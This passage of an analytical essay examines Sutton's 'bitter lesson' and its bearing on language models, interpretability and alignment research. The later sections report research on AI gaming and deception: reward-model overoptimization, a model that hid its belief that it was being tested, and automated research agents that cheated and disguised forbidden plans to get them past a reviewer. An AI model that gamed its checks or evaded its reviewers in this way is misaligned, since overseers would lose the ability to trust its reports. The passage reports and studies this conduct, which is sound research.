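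The addition to quicksort passes Shah's test because it doesn't stop the method from using more compute. The example shows that knowledge can remain useful indefinitely if it meets this condition, but not that knowledge of grammar or chess strategy usually meets it.

The post also mentions AlphaGo, which combined learned judgements about positions with Monte Carlo tree search. Commenters replied that search and learning are the methods Sutton recommends, and that AlphaZero, which learned entirely by playing against itself, later beat AlphaGo. The writer answered that people had still built the rules and a way of searching into AlphaZero, and that only the later MuZero learned without being given the rules. One commenter called the rules constraints, not insights about how to win. That distinction seems right, and a search method that works for several games is not knowledge about Go. But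 the writer is also right that AlphaZero's designers had to choose a search method, so AlphaZero contradicts the lesson only if the lesson is read as saying that designers should build in nothing.

The longest example is about translation. The writer wanted to understand Korean songs, knew only a phrase or two of Korean, and found Google Translate's versions unacceptable. The writer then used the software only to look up words and short phrases, worked out what a person would plausibly be singing, and produced translations that seemed far better. The writer credits the improvement to ideas that developers had thrown away, such as nouns, verbs and how concepts fit together, and proposes giving language models dictionaries and information about parts of speech.

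The post gives no scores and does not name the songs, so nobody can repeat the comparison. It also compares a translation program with an adult who has a lifetime's experience of language and people, and the writer admits to having had far greater scale than the software. That experience could explain the result without explicit grammar. Current language models translate Korean into idiomatic English and account for what a singer probably meant, although nobody has given them a hand-written Korean grammar. They learned the missing context from much more text, as Sutton would have predicted.

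The proposal to give a model reference works has lasted better. A current model can consult a dictionary in its prompt or look up a word online, and developers train models to use browsers and spreadsheets that people designed. These are hybrids, but they fit Shah's test because the tool stays outside the network and a stronger model can make better use of it. One commenter on the post anticipated part of this, saying that techniques that amplify a capable model usually differ from those that were useful before such models existed. The instruction to "think step by step", for instance, would not have helped older question-answering programs.

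### Do language models count?

In his interview with Patel, published on 26 September 2025, Sutton said that language models are clearly a way of using massive computation and will improve with it "up to the limits of the Internet". But he added that the more human knowledge people put into them, the better they do, "so it feels good", which matches the second step of his 2019 sequence. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which he says would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

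But later in the same interview, he said that general methods such as learning and search had "totally won" against systems built on human knowledge, and he found even the success of language models gratifying for that reason. The two remarks are compatible because the lesson is about how methods compare with their rivals. A language model is the general method compared with hand-written grammar rules, but not compared with a machine that needs no human text. No such machine has yet matched language models across the same range of tasks, so the second comparison is still a forecast.

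Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model and let it learn from experience afterwards. Sutton replied that in every earlier case people could have started with human knowledge and then added the scalable method, but in practice this had always turned out badly. He thought people became locked into the human-knowledge approach, though he said he was speculating.

Go is his best example, since AlphaGo first learned from human games and AlphaZero did better without them. But AlphaGo beat the best human players, so human data had not kept it below human level. Go is also unusually easy to learn from scratch. Two programs that move at random will still finish a game, and one of them will win, so there is something to learn from immediately, whereas a program that writes random symbols will practically never prove a theorem. About a week later, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton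 interview*, Patel compared text training to fossil fuels, an intermediate stage that civilisation needed before it could move to renewable energy.

Andrew Trask makes a similar point about compute in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*. He grants that babies and animals do not learn by imitation but says that Sutton is in effect asking developers to run evolution again, which would take an enormous amount of compute. Karpathy's answer, as Zvi reports it in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, was that animals don't start from nothing either, because evolution has already built much into them. These replies make a good case for starting with human text today, but Sutton's argument was about the long run, and they don't show that human text will still be the best start when compute is far cheaper.

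Sutton's more basic objection is that language models have no goal. Prior knowledge, he says, has to be knowledge of something that can turn out to be true or false. A model that only predicts text has no standard for the right thing to say, and it doesn't change when the world's response is unexpected. He makes an exception for mathematics, where a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he considers that closer to planning than to learning how the physical world behaves.

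On LessWrong, Zvi Mowshowitz was mostly baffled by Sutton's position. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, he calls it a reasonable hypothesis that an architecture that keeps learning through contact with the world would be better. But he finds it absurd to say that language models are not intelligent and have no goals. He accuses Sutton of essentialism, meaning that Sutton insists models can never do something even when shown a model doing it. Sutton also complains that current networks generalise poorly to unfamiliar situations, and Mowshowitz replies that humans do too.

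Mowshowitz is persuasive about the definitions, but a better learner could replace language models even if they are intelligent. A commenter on his post made the more important point that developers train reasoning models to reach a correct result, not only to predict what a person would write. That gives the model a goal in Sutton's sense, at least during training. Sutton's exception for mathematics must therefore also cover programming and any other field where a computer can check the result, and his objection is strongest where nobody has a reliable check. Another commenter doubted that models go beyond imitation in subjects such as the origin of life, where they would presumably repeat subtly false theories if their training text contained nothing else.

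Byrnes has since come close to part of Sutton's position. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he imagines a transformer that watches another program learn the Atari game Breakout over a million steps. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and ask it to carry on as the program would. He thinks it could imitate the program's play at a given stage but not its improvement, because the program improved by changing its weights and the transformer can't change its own. He argues that a longer prompt would not help, just as a scratchpad could not replace the twenty years in which a teenager becomes an expert. One commenter cited work from February 2026 that turns new documents into weight updates almost instantly. Byrnes did not count this as continual learning, which in his sense requires wholly new ways of understanding the world and not just new information. He also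 warns readers not to conclude that language models are stupid or cannot reach superintelligence, so his claim is much narrower than the one he made in 2020.

In July 2026 Sutton founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that learn continually. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes him as saying that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. So he has not concluded from his own essay that developers should simply make today's networks larger.

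### Is human text a loophole?

Rogers thinks the success of language models may count against the bitter lesson. She points out that Sutton's essay is about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system, so it does not rule out relying on human knowledge in the training data. A Go program that generates its own data can choose which positions to study and get equally reliable information from all of them. A language model depends on text that people wrote, and the quality of that text depends on why they wrote it. In her view, scaling has therefore made developers more dependent on human knowledge and given them less control over it.

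Rogers also compares current practice with the hand-written rules of early AI. Developers now choose training data to improve particular benchmark scores, which she sees as replacing hundreds of hand-written patterns with hundreds of examples of each. A few patterns in language are very common and many are rare, so almost any large sample covers the common ones, but nobody knows which rare ones are missing. She accepts that synthetic text can help by teaching a model the form of a summary, but says the facts in the summary still have to come from people.

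The best reply is that if human data disqualifies language models, it also disqualifies speech and vision, two of the four cases on which Sutton based the lesson. Older language programs also had human writing, as well as linguists to write their rules, and they still performed worse. In language models, the network extracts the patterns itself, which is what the machinery-only reading recommends. By 2025 Sutton also wanted the data to come from the system's own experience.

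This reply preserves the lesson as a claim about how to use human knowledge, but it doesn't show that anyone can do without that knowledge, which is Rogers's main concern. She limits her claim that it's needed to subjects where it is a large part of what a model has to learn, as opposed to physics or abstract logic. A model can practise algebra against a proof checker for as long as its owner pays for the compute, but it can't work out last week's slang or the terms of a new law that way. Somebody has to write those down first, and Rogers argues that developers will need to give people a reason to keep doing so.

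## What does the lesson imply for interpretability and other safety research?

Sutton concludes that minds are too complex to build in by hand, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to check what an AI system is thinking. Alignment readers have inferred from the lesson that AI designed to be understandable will lose to opaque systems that learn, that researchers who explain trained networks by hand will not keep up as the networks grow, and that safety methods should themselves improve as compute grows. None of these inferences follows from Sutton's text alone, because his four cases compare methods on performance and do not measure how well anyone understood the winning methods.

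### Would structured AI be easier to understand?

People who expect understandable AI to lose usually have in mind systems built from logic, probability or explicit causes. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in a 2022 LessWrong post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, that such systems are no easier to understand than deep learning systems. His example is a small causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks clear only because of its labels. The mathematics would be identical if the labels were random strings, or if the variables were exercise, room temperature and sleep. For Wentworth, interpretability means working out what an internal variable corresponds to in the world, and this is as necessary for a node that someone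 has labelled "tree" as for an unlabelled neuron that seems to respond to trees.

A reviewer agreed with the point but thought the title too strong, because a probabilistic model with five unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to understand than a neural network that needs 5,000 to do the same job. But nobody can understand either model when the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion. The reviewer expected a probabilistic model with general intelligence to contain billions of unlabelled nodes inferred from data.

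Another commenter defended structured systems by pointing to the Unity game engine, a large symbolic model that is too complex for any one person to understand but still far more interpretable than a learned network. Unity is a good example of a large system that people can still interpret. But people wrote its code by hand, and Sutton expects learning to overtake that kind of work. When a computer learns the structure from data instead, the result has Wentworth's problem of missing labels.

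The inference is therefore stronger for hand-built systems than for structured systems in general. It also doesn't follow that the winning method has to be opaque. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a LessWrong post from 2023, argues that large matrices are the easiest to understand of the known ways to build general intelligence. Even reading the strength of one connection could be a massive undertaking in hardware modelled on the brain, whereas anyone with access to a matrix can look up the number. Understanding what that number does takes much more work.

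### Can people explain networks as fast as they grow?

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break networks into understandable components and describe how these work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now favours work that could help safety within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) had already announced a similar move at Google DeepMind, away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

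Lindsey does not invoke Sutton, and much of his argument is about urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the output will miss more. Investigators also need to explain incidents in which models attacked real computer systems. A team could change course for these reasons even if explanation by hand were keeping up, so the change is only modest evidence that explanation by hand is falling behind.

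The tools the team now finds more tractable fit Sutton's pattern better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) starts with two copies of a language model. One turns an activation, a list of numbers from inside the model, into a text description. The other tries to recover the activation from the description alone, and reinforcement learning trains both to make the match closer. Nobody tells the system which concepts to look for, yet its descriptions became more informative during training in all three models the team tried. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

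However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not the description is honest. The two copies could in principle develop wording that works as a code between them but misleads human readers. The researchers therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. Lindsey says that tools of this kind already support monitors at Anthropic but are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

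Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more hopeful about studying networks directly. Researchers had found single neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, instead blames weak tools and faults in the design of InceptionV1, an early image model. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% are with later design improvements and no change in size or training data. He says researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, though he calls his account a working hypothesis. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal et al. (2026) found neurons to be sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly.

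Engineers had made those design changes to help deep networks learn, and in this case the changes also made the networks easier to understand. This is evidence against the idea that a stronger system must be more opaque. It is weaker support for explaining networks by hand, because Cammarata wants AI agents to run the experiments on a large scale. Even with a description of every neuron, researchers would still have to explain how millions of them combine to produce a decision.

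### The Sweet Lesson

Jesse Hoogland applied Sutton's idea to safety methods in *The Sweet Lesson*, a LessWrong post from May 2025. He claims that solutions to AI safety should scale with compute, as a corollary of the bitter lesson. He gives several examples of research that aims at this:

- **Deliberative alignment.** A model reasons about a written set of rules before it answers, so more computation at the time of use should make its answers safer.
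- **Debate.** AI assistants argue with each other, and a longer, deeper debate should make people more confident that the training encourages honesty.
- **Automated interpretability.** A program searches for explanations of a network and finds the most important first, so a larger compute budget explains more of the network's behaviour.
- **Scientist AI.** Yoshua Bengio's proposed guardrail estimates the probability of catastrophic harm, and the estimate should converge on the correct one as compute increases.

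Hoogland wants each method's ideal limit, the result it would approach with unlimited resources, to be safe, because a method could improve with compute and still converge on something unsafe. In deliberative alignment, the model might absorb the rules or learn shortcuts that only resemble following them. In debate, a dishonest assistant might win with an argument too complicated for anyone to refute. In interpretability, the dangerous behaviour might lie in the part that the program explains last.

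Hoogland borrows a division of labour from a talk by Geoffrey Irving, a co-inventor of debate. Theorists work out what happens in the limit, and experimenters check whether the theory's conditions hold in practice, for instance whether learning has converged. Alignment theorists had long studied ideal predictors and decision-makers. Hoogland thinks they can now study the limits of methods that developers actually use, because they know roughly what kind of system general AI might be.

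Requiring safety methods to improve with compute is useful, but a method could meet this requirement and still not help. Improvement with compute can be very slow, as the scaling laws for language models show. A debate that becomes reliable only after a million rounds is safe in theory but impractical to run. The supervised system also gets more compute, so a safety method has to improve fast enough to keep up with it.

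One commenter asked, half jokingly, if this was why people called it scalable alignment, and said they were confused about what was new. The reply was that scalable oversight means extending human-level supervision to systems beyond human ability, which is not necessarily the same as reliably converting compute into alignment. Debate and similar techniques often do improve with compute, but researchers tend to hope for this without saying so. The distinction seems right, because a way of splitting hard questions into parts that people can check would count as scalable oversight even if extra compute didn't improve it. Hoogland's contribution is mostly to make improvement with compute an explicit requirement.

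### Which problems does scale already solve?

Hoogland says in a footnote that an earlier paper made a related point about which problems to work on, while his own point is about what the solutions should look like. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) cites Sutton and advises safety researchers to focus on flaws that will remain or appear in larger models. The title refers to presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety.

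To find such cases, they combined 12 ability tests into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on this score and their ranking on various safety benchmarks. A high positive correlation means more capable models tend to do better on the safety benchmark, and a negative one means they tend to do worse.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
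|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33% |
| GCG | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −28% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's view | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks hazardous biological knowledge | −88% |

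About half the benchmarks largely tracked general ability. Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers should spend less effort on properties that will probably improve anyway, and more on problems such as misuse, which get worse with scale. They also want to judge a new safety technique partly by whether it makes safety improve with scale, which is close to Hoogland's requirement.

These are correlations among models available by 2024, and new training methods could change them. A score can also rise without the underlying problem going away. For example, a model can learn to recognise a moral norm, which ETHICS tests, without becoming more likely to follow it. Ren and colleagues allow for this by limiting their advice to benchmarks that meaningfully capture a safety property, but deciding which benchmarks do so is much of the difficulty.

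Roger Dearnaley, an AI engineer, applied the lesson to model training in *A Bitter Lesson Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* (July 2024). Developers usually train a model on human text, which includes deception and selfishness, and then suppress the bad behaviour. Dearnaley cites a proof that a suitable prompt can always bring back behaviour that later training has only made unlikely. He would instead train the model from the start on synthetic text that always shows AI behaving well.

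In the simplest version, every character in the text would care about the wellbeing of all humanity. Dearnaley rejects this version because the model would learn nothing about real people and might treat them as impostors. His revised dataset includes both realistic humans and well-behaved AIs, with markers to distinguish them. Developers would then restrict the model to the AI role.

The proposal follows Sutton in preferring data to elaborate training schemes. But a person or another AI still has to decide how an aligned AI should behave in each situation, and training on a larger dataset would reinforce any mistakes in those decisions.

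### When the score is only a proxy

The main objection to applying Sutton's lesson to alignment is that the tasks he discussed had a clear score, whereas a developer who wants an honest model usually has to settle for a proxy, such as whether a judge finds its answers honest. More compute will improve performance on the proxy, but Sutton's argument doesn't imply that the model will also become more honest.

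Reward models show how the two can come apart. Developers use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train assistants, and the process can go wrong in five steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices and give each answer a score.
3. They train the language model to produce answers that score highly.
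4. At first the answers really do improve, and both the measured and the true reward rise.
5. The language model then moves towards answers unlike those that people compared. It finds ones that the reward model overrates, so the measured reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this without paying for huge numbers of human judgments. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the true reward. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices.

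One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. They used d for how far this selection had moved the answers from the model's original ones (d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The gain in true reward, R, followed the formula

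R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are fitted constants. When d is small, R rises almost in proportion to it. R peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The team had fitted the formula on values of n up to 1,000, and its predictions held up at 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of d inside the brackets.

Random errors in the reward model explain part of the gap, because picking the highest-scoring answer favors answers that the model overrated by chance. But under simple assumptions, such errors would only slow the rise in true reward, not reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

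A commenter on Hoogland's post used the same paper to argue that more compute helps. With the language model's size fixed, larger reward models kept the measured and true rewards closer together. In the formula, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. If β halved and α stayed the same, the peak would be twice as far away and twice as high. A larger language model exploited the reward model no more than a smaller one did, although the team tried only two sizes.

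This reply is good but incomplete, because there is still a peak as long as β is above zero. The true reward in the experiment was also only another model's score. Gao and colleagues say their set-up misses cases where people's choices differ from what they want, as when a robot hand learned only to appear to grasp a ball. They also warn that their laws may no longer hold once models are capable enough to manipulate the reward deliberately.

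Preference data may set a further limit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far developers let the language model move, measured as a divergence. If the number of comparisons limits the gain, doubling the gain requires raising that number to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very well.

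The proof covers every way of turning comparisons into a reward model, so under its assumptions, making the reward model larger does not remove the limit. But it assumes that a comparison gives no information about any answer outside the pair. A real reward model starts from a network that already encodes a lot about what people like, so the limit may be looser in practice. Even so, Shah's old complaint that Sutton neglected data seems especially relevant here.

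### Can compute do the safety research?

Safety research might also scale if AI systems did it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Teams of five Claude agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models, with about half an hour on one GPU for each attempt. The teams worked for up to 48 hours, and their scores rose steadily on all ten failures.

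The best methods also worked on benchmarks that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while ideas from human researchers closed 20%. However, the 28 human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The models also got worse at following instructions in all ten cases. In five cases the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points, and the team's check could reliably detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points.

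Chen and colleagues do not invoke Sutton, but this is what his lesson would predict for any safety problem that has a score. The score also needs protection from the agents, which the team caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran the same method to get a lucky result, but in eight it tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. Gao and colleagues had thought the models of 2022 were too weak for this sort of manipulation.

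AI has done much worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better research proposal in each of 92 pairs and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

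By contrast, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed problem in AI development and let them design a series of experiments and see the results of each. The best model needed less than half the experimental compute that the best human expert used to reach the same score. Baig and colleagues had no experimental check and used human agreement as the standard. The two studies differ in other ways too, but their different results are what we would expect if AI research skill is growing fastest where experiments can correct mistakes. Baig and colleagues do not present their result as a test of Sutton's lesson.

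In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) proposes giving AI the tasks that have a number to raise, while people choose which numbers matter. This is sensible, but the chosen numbers may not measure the right thing. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, reports that the metrics often failed to capture the intent of the task. Each run also produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-heavy changes, and researchers who read them often came away with the wrong impression. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI deliberately sabotages the work.

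Chen and colleagues also expect harder failures to take longer to study. Some may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would rule out testing hundreds of fixes at half an hour each. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.
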